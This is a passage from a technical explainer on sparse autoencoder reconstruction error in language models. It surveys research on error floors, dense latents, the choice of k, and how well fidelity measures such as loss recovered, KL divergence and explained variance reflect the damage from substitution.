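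The formula describes small values of k on one family of models. As k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial, but the formula would still give a floor of 12% at k = 10,000. The floor is also specific to one training method, and a better method might reach a lower error with the same n and k.

No error floor above zero can hold for every number of latents n. Gao and colleagues point out that even with k = 1, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly if it had enough latents to cover the whole space with directions. It would need an absurd number of them, and they would tell us nothing about the model. The fit supports only the weaker claim that part of the error falls so slowly over the tested sizes that a constant describes it well. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected to need this constant, but included it because it made the fits substantially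 better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, and that adding latents reduces the error from these only very slowly.

Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of SAEs of increasing size on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token. This curve also levelled off above zero, which makes it less likely that the floor is due to something peculiar to GPT-4. However, the Gemma floor is also an extrapolation beyond the SAEs anyone had trained.

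### Predicting the error from the activation

A floor doesn't show what the remaining error consists of. To investigate this, Engels and colleagues measured how much of e they could predict from x with a linear map, which multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset. They studied 329 SAEs, using JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and TopK SAEs (k = 50) from Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

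Engels and colleagues used activations from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They skipped the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of these and measured accuracy on the other 97,000.

Their main result is that a linear function of x predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. The figures varied with the SAE and the layer, from 15% to 72% of the variance for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length. The vector figures were lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents per token.

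The toy example shows why part of e can be linear in x. If the SAE has no latent for the third axis, its error is (0, 0, x₃) on every token, and a matrix that keeps the third coordinate and zeroes the others predicts it perfectly. Crowding usually produces an error that isn't linear. With all three latents and k = 2, the activation (3, 2, 0.5) loses its third coordinate and (3, 0.5, 2) loses its second. Which coordinate is lost depends on how the three compare, so no single matrix can predict the error for all activations. But a latent that nearly always ranks below the cut-off leaves the same linear error as a missing latent.

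Squared length isn't a linear function of a vector, but a linear map can still predict the squared length of x if x is a sum of perpendicular features that each have a fixed value when active. Suppose x has three coordinates, which are either zero or equal to 3, 2 and 0.5 respectively. The inner product of x with (3, 2, 0.5) then always equals the squared length of x. For x = (3, 0, 0.5), both are 9.25. The same is true of the error e if it is a sparse sum of such features, so a predictable squared length is a hint that e contains features the SAE hasn't learned.

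Shrinkage alone doesn't explain why the error vector is predictable. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with x. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

They call the predicted part of e the *linear error* and the rest the *nonlinear error*:

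linear error = Bx, nonlinear error = e − Bx

where B is the fitted matrix, with its offset left out of the notation. In the middle layers they examined, the two parts behaved differently as the SAEs grew. At a fixed number of active latents per token, wider SAEs had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat. The difference showed up on individual tokens too. Larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones, and the nonlinear error on those tokens hardly changed.

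Engels and colleagues then ran further tests to see whether the two parts differ in content:

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Can x linearly predict its squared length? | Yes, well | Notably less well |
| Variance that a new SAE trained on it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| How well a language model can explain that SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points better | About 5 percentage points worse |
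| Effect of replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit | Accounts for most of the improvement | Almost unchanged |

The two new SAEs were trained on errors from a single Gemma Scope SAE, for which the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in size. All the results suggest that the linear part contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear part, but the differences between the two new SAEs are modest. A new SAE can explain about 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that part isn't pure noise.

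The split matters less for the language model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy this reversed. Each part reversed about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. Both parts therefore contain something that the later layers use. Discarding both can do a lot of damage, depending on how sensitive those layers are.

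The linear and nonlinear parts of the error may correspond to different terms in the formula for e. Engels and colleagues propose that linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense content, and nonlinear error mostly of mistakes with features the SAE has learned. They tested this on artificial activations, using an SAE's own reconstructions as the originals. They added random noise to these to imitate dense content, and to the new reconstructions to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The estimated amounts correlated with the amounts of noise added, at 0.98 for dense content and 0.90 for mistakes.

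This only partly supports the proposal. The method worked poorly on activations built from random directions instead of an SAE's own. An SAE's real mistakes also depend on x, unlike the random noise in the test, and any mistake that is linear in x would count as linear error. The sizes of the two parts are measured, but what each part consists of is still a hypothesis.

### Latents that are active on most tokens

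Some of the best evidence about dense content comes from what SAEs do reconstruct. Most latents are active on very few tokens, but trained SAEs usually also have some *dense latents*, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. When a top-k SAE represents a property that is present on most tokens, the property's latent takes up one of the k places on each of those tokens. With k = 50 and ten dense latents active, only 40 places remain for everything specific to the token.

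Dense latents are often hard to interpret, and some researchers have treated them as a flaw in training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on removing them from JumpReLU SAEs, and the training of Gemma Scope 2 penalises latents that are active too often. Suppressing dense latents should improve the SAE if they are artefacts, but if they represent something in the activation, it risks moving that content into the error e or spreading it over many other latents.

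In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by retraining. They trained top-k SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the activations. A new SAE trained on the modified activations learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents either. Their number stabilized early in training and didn't fall afterward.

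If dense latents were an artefact of the training procedure, they should have reappeared after the subspace was removed, so this result is good evidence that something in the activations produces them. It doesn't show that each dense latent matches a feature, and the geometry suggests that many don't. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An active latent's value is normally positive, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive on one token and negative on the next. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one member of the pair is active on almost every token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that the subspace stays much the same when an SAE starts training from a different random seed, but the individual dense latents change.

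Sun and colleagues also studied what the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent. Some track the token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others, mostly in early layers, distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. In the last layer they studied in detail, about 20% of the dense latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that start with the same letter.

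Another group of latents in that layer lies largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. These make up about 0.4% of all latents but 40% of the dense ones. Sun and colleagues found that removing some of these directions from the activation changed how evenly the model spread probability over the possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when they froze the scale factor that the model uses to normalise the length of its activations. The model apparently uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that normalisation, so a latent can have a function even when the tokens it responds to don't suggest one.

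In the middle layers, some pairs of latents seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair appeared to separate passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference, and in another the same pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs while it continued a text, then had another language model judge, from examples, which side of the pair each continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs they list, when the examples came from the same text, the judge was unsure in at most about 5% of cases. When they came from other texts, it was unsure in 53 to 80%. These latents may mark whichever topic is active, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to describe.

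Their categories cover less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that the model depends on dense content. They let a small dense channel beside the SAE absorb 24 dimensions of the activation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing those dimensions multiplied the model's cross-entropy loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions with the greatest variance, which are nearly the same geometrically, multiplied it by only 2.8. With the dense channel, the SAE also had up to 84% fewer dense latents.

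Together, these results make it unlikely that dense latents are mainly artefacts. Activations seem to contain a compact part that is present on most tokens and that the model depends on. It is much less certain whether a given dense latent is a feature.

### How a wrong k mixes features

So far we have taken the SAE's learned directions as given, but k also affects which directions it learns. When k is too small, the SAE can lower its reconstruction error during training by learning the wrong directions.

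*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a small example. Two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each have value 1 when active. Only f₁ is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents and k = 1.

If each latent matches one feature, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features occur, it misses one, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the error rises to about 0.31 when f₁ occurs alone but falls to about 0.08 when both occur, and the average drops to 0.15. The SAE could even reach zero error with one latent for f₁ and another for f₁ + f₂, but then no latent would represent f₂ by itself.

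This is the tilting from the previous section's gradient calculation, where a selected latent moves towards whatever part of the error regularly occurs with it. If k is too small, the error always has such a part. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for a simplified top-k SAE with any number of perpendicular features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error if some tokens have more than k active features, so training would move away from the correct directions even if it started there.

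In experiments with five artificial features, two of them active on average, a BatchTopK SAE trained with an average k of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution and was trained with an average k of 1.8. When one feature was correlated with the other four, training added its direction to all four of their latents, or subtracted it if the correlation was negative. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features.

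The proof doesn't fully account for these results. It assumes only that the features sometimes occur together, and it always predicts a positive admixture. One likely reason is that the trained SAEs have an offset and the SAE in the proof doesn't. An offset can add the average amount of a feature to every reconstruction, and a latent that tends to be active when this feature is absent can then reduce the error by subtracting the feature.

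A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 active on average. With an average k of 11, the SAE found the true features. With an average k of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the correct directions and the same average k. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would mean choosing the one with mixed latents. With an average k of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

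Whether k rose or fell during training also mattered. An SAE trained with k falling from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while one trained with k rising from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. This favours recipes that lower k during training, provided they don't end too low.

Nobody knows the correct k for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. This average should rise when k is wrong, because latents that each contain a bit of the same feature have more similar directions. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true k. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and compared the average with performance on more than 100 classification tasks that use only a few latents each. The average rose sharply when k fell below about 200, and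 classification was best just above that point.

For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best k at around 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have fewer than 100 active latents per token, and the two recipes for Gemma 2 2B in the previous section's table use at most 64 and 128. Some of those SAEs may not be badly mixed, because the best k depends on the model and should be lower for an SAE with fewer latents, which can represent fewer of the active features. On some layers the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of k, so they recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. They tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs but not plain TopK, which they expect to behave like BatchTopK.

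There may be no single correct value of k. On Gemma 2 2B, some latents appeared to be cleaner at an average k of 750 than at 200, while others looked more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that k was still too low for some latents and already too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on the classification tasks when many latents were active.

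Choosing a better k would probably improve the latents more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. According to the formula for GPT-4, raising k from 32 to 200 lowers the error floor only from 0.20 to 0.17.

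## How much does full substitution change the model's behaviour?

Researchers measure the effect of reconstruction error by running the language model twice on the same text, once with the original activation x and once with its reconstruction x̂, and comparing the predictions. They report the difference as a rise in cross-entropy loss, a KL divergence, a percentage of "loss recovered", an equivalent amount of pretraining compute, or a change in accuracy on a set of tasks. The same substitution can look nearly harmless on one measure and severe on another, even when a single SAE replaces the activation at a single layer.

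### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The simplest measure is the loss on x̂ minus the loss on x, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A rise of 0.1 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct token has fallen by about 10%, and a rise of 1 nat means a fall of 63%. McDougall and colleagues call this difference delta loss and use it as one of their two main measures of fidelity for Gemma Scope 2.

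The rise in loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the damage is spread across tokens. An average rise of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 nats on every token, or 10 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. Decreases in loss on some tokens also offset increases on others, since a damaged model will sometimes give the correct token a higher probability by accident.

KL divergence doesn't have the second problem, because it is never negative on any token. In the earlier three-token example, where the altered model swaps the probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 of the second and third tokens, the loss rises by 1.39 if the second token comes next and falls by 1.39 if the third does. If the three tokens really occur with the frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average rise is

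0.4 · 1.39 − 0.1 · 1.39 = 0.42

which is exactly the KL divergence. The two measures always agree in this way when the text follows the original model's own probabilities. On real text they differ wherever the original model was wrong. KL divergence counts every departure from the original model as damage, including a departure that happens to improve the prediction.

### Loss recovered

It's hard to tell whether a rise of 0.2 nats is large. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from a much cruder intervention, which sets the whole activation to zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, define the score as

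loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the original model's loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that substitution leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0 means that it raises the loss as much as zeroing does. The score is negative if substitution raises the loss more than zeroing (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the corresponding score for KL divergence, which is 1 minus the ratio of the divergence under substitution to the divergence under zeroing.

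Suppose that the original loss is 2, the loss under substitution is 3 and the loss under zeroing is 13. Then

loss recovered = (3 − 13) / (2 − 13) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

The score looks good even though the loss has risen by a full nat, because the zeroed model is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero partway through a model deletes everything the earlier layers computed, along with the token's own embedding. The zeroed model's loss of 13 nats is worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by giving every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability.

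Real models behave much like the example. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose training collapsed on SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The model's loss was 11.76 nats with the activation ablated, about the same as guessing uniformly among 128,000 tokens, and 10.25 with the collapsed SAE's reconstruction. The paper reports this as 17.5% recovery, which implies that the original loss was about 3.1 and that ablation raised it by about 8.6 nats. An SAE that recovered 90% of that increase would still leave the loss 0.86 nats above the original.

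Some of the collapsed SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than always returning the average activation, which would have given an explained variance of 0. Their explained variance fell as low as −4.3. But none of them did more damage than ablation, so their recovery scores never fell below zero. A positive recovery score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE works.

The score also depends on H₀, which the SAE doesn't affect. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 7, the same one-nat rise would have counted as 80% recovered instead of 91%. A reader who has only the percentage can't convert it back into nats, and percentages from different models or layers may not be comparable.

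### Equivalent pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues object to loss recovered on these grounds and propose a different scale. A language model's loss falls along a predictable curve as training compute increases. They use this curve to find how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the loss H*, and report that as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing them. But the resulting loss was still as high as that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

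Some invented numbers show how both can be true. If zeroing raised the loss by 11 nats, a recovery of 98.2% would leave a rise of 0.2 nats. Now suppose that the original loss is 2 and that the loss depends on compute C as

L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5 · (C/C₀)^−0.15

where C₀ is the compute that the original model used. A loss of 2.2 then corresponds to about 11% of C₀. Near the end of training a great deal of compute buys a small improvement in loss, so a small increase in loss cancels a great deal of compute.

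The curve also flattens as models improve. On the same invented curve, a model trained with ten times the compute would have a loss of 1.85, and a rise of 0.2 nats would give it the loss of a model trained with about 5% of its compute. An SAE that raises the loss of a stronger model by the same number of nats therefore does worse on the compute scale, but loss recovered hardly reflects this difference.

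One drawback of the compute scale is that it needs a reliable scaling curve for the model being studied. Gao and colleagues had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, but a researcher studying a single open model may have nothing similar. The scale can also be misread as showing that the SAE captures a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. A model running on reconstructions may reach the same loss as a smaller model while making different mistakes. For example, it could keep most common abilities but lose a few rare ones completely.

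The length of the test passages matters too. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments, and they note that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. The 10% figure therefore comes only from tokens near the start of a passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. Substitution could do more damage on longer texts, although training the SAE on longer passages might reduce that damage. McDougall and colleagues tested Gemma Scope 2 on 1,024-token passages, so the two projects' results aren't strictly comparable, even when both are given in nats.

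### High explained variance, large rise in loss

Explained variance takes less compute than any of these measures because it doesn't require running the later layers, so researchers would like to use it as a substitute. Ohagwu (2026), in *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, tested whether it works as one, on a small scale, with top-k SAEs on two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The main experiment used 36 SAEs, one for each of six values of k at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions and was trained on 10 million tokens, far fewer than the 500 million or 1 billion in several recent recipes.

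At the middle layer with k = 8, the results were:

| Model | Explained variance | Rise in loss | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.807 | 66% | 53% to 83% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 76% | 62% to 95% |

The rises are percentages of each model's original loss. If the original loss were 3 nats, a 76% rise would add about 2.3 nats. If setting the activations to zero gave a loss of 13 nats, the reconstruction would still score 77% on loss recovered.

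The SAE on the larger model explained far more variance and did slightly more damage. The intervals overlap, so this pair of results doesn't establish that the damage was greater in the larger model. The same pattern held at all six values of k, from 8 to 256, which is better evidence, although the difference in damage was below four percentage points from k = 32 upwards. Ohagwu trained only one SAE for each setting, so the intervals reflect the choice of test passages but not variation between training runs. In another set of runs that added Pythia-160M, the damage increased with model size at k = 8 and 16, but not consistently at 32 and 64. Every pair of intervals in that set also overlapped.

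The SAE for Pythia-410M left less than 4% of the variance unexplained, yet full substitution raised the loss by at least 62%, the lower end of the interval.

Ohagwu attributes Pythia-410M's high explained variance to its activations varying much more than Pythia-70M's. The average squared error per token was 161 for Pythia-410M and 44 for Pythia-70M, so the larger model's reconstructions were worse in absolute terms. But its variance was 18 times as large (4,131 compared with 227), so the error was a smaller fraction of the variance.

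Most of that variance lies along one direction. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the variance is spread over, and Ohagwu reports a value of 1.18 for this layer of Pythia-410M. A value that low means a single direction accounts for at least 85% of the variance. An SAE that reproduced only this direction would have an explained variance of at least 0.85.

The error looks larger when every token counts equally. Averaged over tokens, the error was 58% as long as the activation for Pythia-410M and 51% for Pythia-70M. An average error of 58% is compatible with an explained variance of 0.961 only if activation lengths vary enormously between tokens. A few extremely long activations, like those that often occur at the first token of a text, would have this effect, because they dominate the variance but count as single tokens in the average. Ohagwu didn't test whether they were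 responsible.

### How much of the damage came from short training

With so little training, many latents in these SAEs were never active on the test passages. Ohagwu retrained three of the SAEs for longer:

| Model | k | Training tokens | Rise in loss | Latents active on the test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 10 million | 66% | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 50 million | 33% | 44% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 10 million | 27% | 62% |
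| Pythia-70M | 32 | 100 million | 10% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 10 million | 29% | 50% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 100 million | 8% | 94% |

Longer training removed half of the damage at k = 8 and well over half at k = 32. At k = 32, the larger model had been damaged more than the smaller one, but after longer training it was damaged slightly less. Larger models therefore seemed to be damaged more at least partly because training had stopped early. Stopping early affects a larger SAE more because each of its latents gets fewer useful updates.

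The SAE that gave the 76% figure was not among those retrained. A second SAE trained the same way, again on 10 million tokens, raised the loss by 73% and used only 12% of its latents on the test text, so much of the damage in the original might also disappear with more training. The 76% figure shows that an SAE can have an explained variance of 0.961 and still do severe damage, but it isn't a good estimate of how much damage a well-trained top-k SAE does to Pythia-410M.

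Explained variance only weakly tracked the improvement from retraining. For Pythia-70M at k = 8, retraining halved the increase in loss but raised explained variance only from 0.807 to 0.863.

Researchers do use explained variance alone to check that an SAE is good enough. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation, reports as a sanity check that SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B left 1% to 18% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The best layers were late, at 1% to 3%, and the worst were among layers 2 to 7. The model may well still predict well with these SAEs' reconstructions substituted in, but Ohagwu's SAE on Pythia-410M, which left 4% unexplained, would have been among the better ones here.

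### Equal error, unequal damage

Squared error can still be a good guide to how much substitution changes the model's behaviour when the SAEs being compared are of the same kind. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and changed only the size of the SAE, both KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy fell as squared error fell, following a clean power law.

This relationship does not hold across different kinds of SAE. On GPT-2 small with 128 active latents, top-k SAEs did less damage to the model's behaviour than other types with the same squared error. They also had the best trade-off between sparsity and error. Comparing the SAEs by squared error alone would capture only the second advantage, and so underestimate the benefit of top-k.

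Changing k after training also breaks the relationship, because the extra error from too large a k does comparatively little damage.

Not all variants of top-k share its advantage. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B at k = 32 and 64, BatchTopK had lower error than JumpReLU but damaged the model at least as much, so an error of a given size did more damage with BatchTopK.

In a broader comparison in 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one middle layer each in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. For the largest SAEs on Gemma with fewer than 100 active latents, they ranked BatchTopK first by loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. The differences mostly disappeared between 100 and 500 active latents, though P-Annealing and ReLU still recovered less. Larger dictionaries generally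 recovered more of the loss.

The effect also depends on which activation is replaced. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for the residual stream and for the separate outputs of each layer's attention and MLP blocks, which are added to the stream. McDougall and colleagues found that all three kinds left a similar fraction of the variance unexplained, but substituting the residual-stream reconstructions consistently raised the loss more. They had seen the same pattern in the first Gemma Scope.

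We would expect this from the structure of a transformer. An MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so if an SAE distorts that output, the contributions of earlier layers still reach later layers intact. A residual-stream SAE distorts the sum of all those earlier contributions. An explained variance of 0.9 therefore reflects a much more serious loss on the residual stream than on an MLP output.

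Even recent, well-trained SAEs damage the model's predictions. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the rise in cross-entropy as significant even for SAEs trained using the language model's own gradients. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, reduced the damage from ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that others had released, at the same sparsity, by giving them a trainable activation function and fine-tuning them for at most 25 minutes on one consumer GPU.

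### Accuracy on tasks

Loss on ordinary text averages over many tokens that are easy to predict. A model might keep most of its performance by this measure and still fail at answering questions, so some researchers test it on tasks with the reconstructions in place. Anders and Bloom did this in 2024 with standard language benchmarks, according to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

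*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of a model that takes both images and text, shows that the two kinds of test can give very different results. It reports that SAEs on this model recovered about as much of the loss, relative to zeroing, as SAEs on text-only models. The test text came from the same kind of data as the training text, mostly image captions with simple instructions. When the model answered questions about images, its accuracy fell slightly if reconstructions replaced only the activations at image tokens. Replacing the activations at all tokens reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model failed to give coherent answers.

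The paper's proposed explanation is that the questions, which were multiple-choice and had more complex wording than the captions, were unlike the SAEs' training data. Substituting at all positions also alters far more of the input than substituting at image tokens alone, but the loss-recovered tests covered all positions too and did not reveal this failure. A recovery score applies to the text it was measured on. For an SAE trained on general web text, the equivalent risk would be greatest on specialised material, such as code or mathematics, if the training text contained little of it.

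Accuracy can also hide damage. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.9, and substitution lowers this to 0.4, with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the wrong answers. The loss on the right answer rises by 0.81 nats, but the model still chooses it, so its accuracy is unchanged. On a question where the model was nearly undecided, a shift from 0.40 to 0.35 could change the answer. Benchmark accuracy mostly reflects damage on questions that the model only just gets right, and once it has fallen to chance, it can't reflect further damage.

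A task score therefore needs to be reported with the original model's accuracy, the chance level and the loss. It's also worth reporting tasks separately, because an average could hide that a model can no longer do arithmetic if it still does well on grammar. That would matter a lot to someone using the SAE to study arithmetic.

### Good predictions from poor latents

A good score on these measures, like a high explained variance, doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything. An autoencoder without a sparsity limit could get a perfect score on every measure by copying x, and we would learn nothing about the model.

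*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at its random starting values. Substituting their reconstructions gave only modestly worse cross-entropy and KL divergence than substituting those of fully trained SAEs. A variant whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes did better. Most of a ReLU SAE's performance on these measures therefore doesn't depend on learning new directions.

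The ranking in *SAEBench* supports this. Matryoshka SAEs recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they did best on five of the benchmark's eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. These included tests of whether a single latent detects a given concept and whether separate concepts have separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), SAEs trained directly on the language model's predictions had similar cross-entropy scores to ordinary SAEs but did notably worse on several of the same tests.

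Gao and colleagues tried to measure damage and interpretability together. For each latent in their SAEs on GPT-2 small, they automatically generated an explanation made of short token patterns that should activate it. They predicted the latent's values from these patterns, decoded the predicted values instead of the real ones, and substituted the result into the model. The loss then reflects only the part of the activation that the explanations account for. It was lower than the loss of a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, and it improved with more latents and with a smaller k. That model is a weak baseline, but the patterns were also very simple, and richer explanations might recover more.

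## Why can a small reconstruction error cause a large change in the output?

SAE training penalises the squared length of the reconstruction error regardless of its direction, so any error of length 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss. But the later layers of the language model multiply some components of the activation by large weights and others by weights close to zero, so two errors of the same length can have very different effects on the output.

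### Equal lengths, unequal effects

Let m(x) be a number that we can read off the model's output, such as its *logit* for one possible next token. (Logits are the scores that the model's last step, the softmax, turns into probabilities.) The gradient of m, written g, gives the rate at which m changes with each coordinate of x. Substitution moves the activation from x to x − e, so for a small error

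m(x̂) − m(x) ≈ −g · e

The change is large if e is long and lines up well with g.

In the three-number example, x = (3, 2, 0.5) and the SAE drops the third coordinate. Suppose that the later layers compute

m = 0.2x₁ + 4x₃

so that g = (0.2, 0, 4). On the original activation, m = 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. On the reconstruction (3, 2, 0), it is 0.6. The SAE explains 98.1% of the variance, and substituting its reconstruction removes more than three quarters of m. Most other errors of the same length would have done less:

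| Error e | Squared error | Change in m |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random direction, length 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.16 (root mean square) |

Random errors raise m as often as they lower it, so their average effect is zero and we have to square the changes before averaging. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the mean of (g · e)² is ‖g‖²‖e‖²/d. The root-mean-square change is therefore

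‖g‖ ‖e‖ / √d = 4.005 · 0.5 / √3 = 1.16

The SAE's error changes m by 1.7 times this amount because it is almost parallel to g. This is close to the maximum in three dimensions. In d dimensions, an error exactly parallel to g has √d times the effect of a typical random error of the same size, and √3 is about 1.7. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, so the factor can be as large as 28.

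Training doesn't steer e towards sensitive directions, but an SAE can drop components that vary little from token to token without adding much to the squared error, and so still have a high explained variance. If the output depends on those components, substitution makes it much worse. Ohagwu gives this explanation for the Pythia SAEs that combined high explained variance with large rises in loss. It fits those results, but Ohagwu did not measure g and lists error measures weighted by sensitivity as future work.

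### The formula for KL divergence

KL divergence needs a different formula. It is zero when e = 0 and never negative, so e = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first term that remains is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

Here F is the Fisher information matrix of the model's output, carried back to the layer where the SAE sits. It is a product of three matrices:

F = JᵀHJ

J is the Jacobian of the later layers, a table of how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of x. Multiplying J by −e gives the approximate change in every logit. H depends only on the model's next-token probabilities, and it makes eᵀFe equal to the variance of those logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. This variance is large when the error raises the logit of one likely token and lowers that of another, and zero when the error adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the predictions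 unchanged.

*FishBack* (2026) derives this formula for steering, where a researcher deliberately adds a vector to the activation, but the same mathematics applies to a reconstruction error. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that F is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at e = 0. The curvature of the later layers does not contribute there because it is multiplied by a gradient that is zero.

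For a random error of the same length, the average of the quadratic term is

½ ‖e‖² tr(F)/d

The trace, tr(F), is the sum of the diagonal entries of F, so tr(F)/d is the model's average sensitivity over all d directions. Where the approximation holds, an SAE's error changes the output more than random noise of equal length when the error lies mostly in directions of above-average sensitivity.

In the example, suppose m is the gap between the logits of the right token and its only competitor. The model then gives the right token a probability of 0.93 on x and 0.65 on x̂. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.13 for the SAE's error, three times the average of 0.043 for random errors of the same length. The actual KL divergence for the SAE's error is 0.23, because the error is too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate.

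Cross-entropy loss on a single token has a first-order term, like any other m, so substitution can lower it as well as raise it.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that two activations can be close in ordinary distance but far apart as measured by F. The paper does not compute F in its experiments, and the evidence on real models comes mostly from substituting vectors and measuring the result.

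### How the error travels through the later layers

J combines the effects of every later layer into one matrix. In a transformer those layers apply three main operations to the error.

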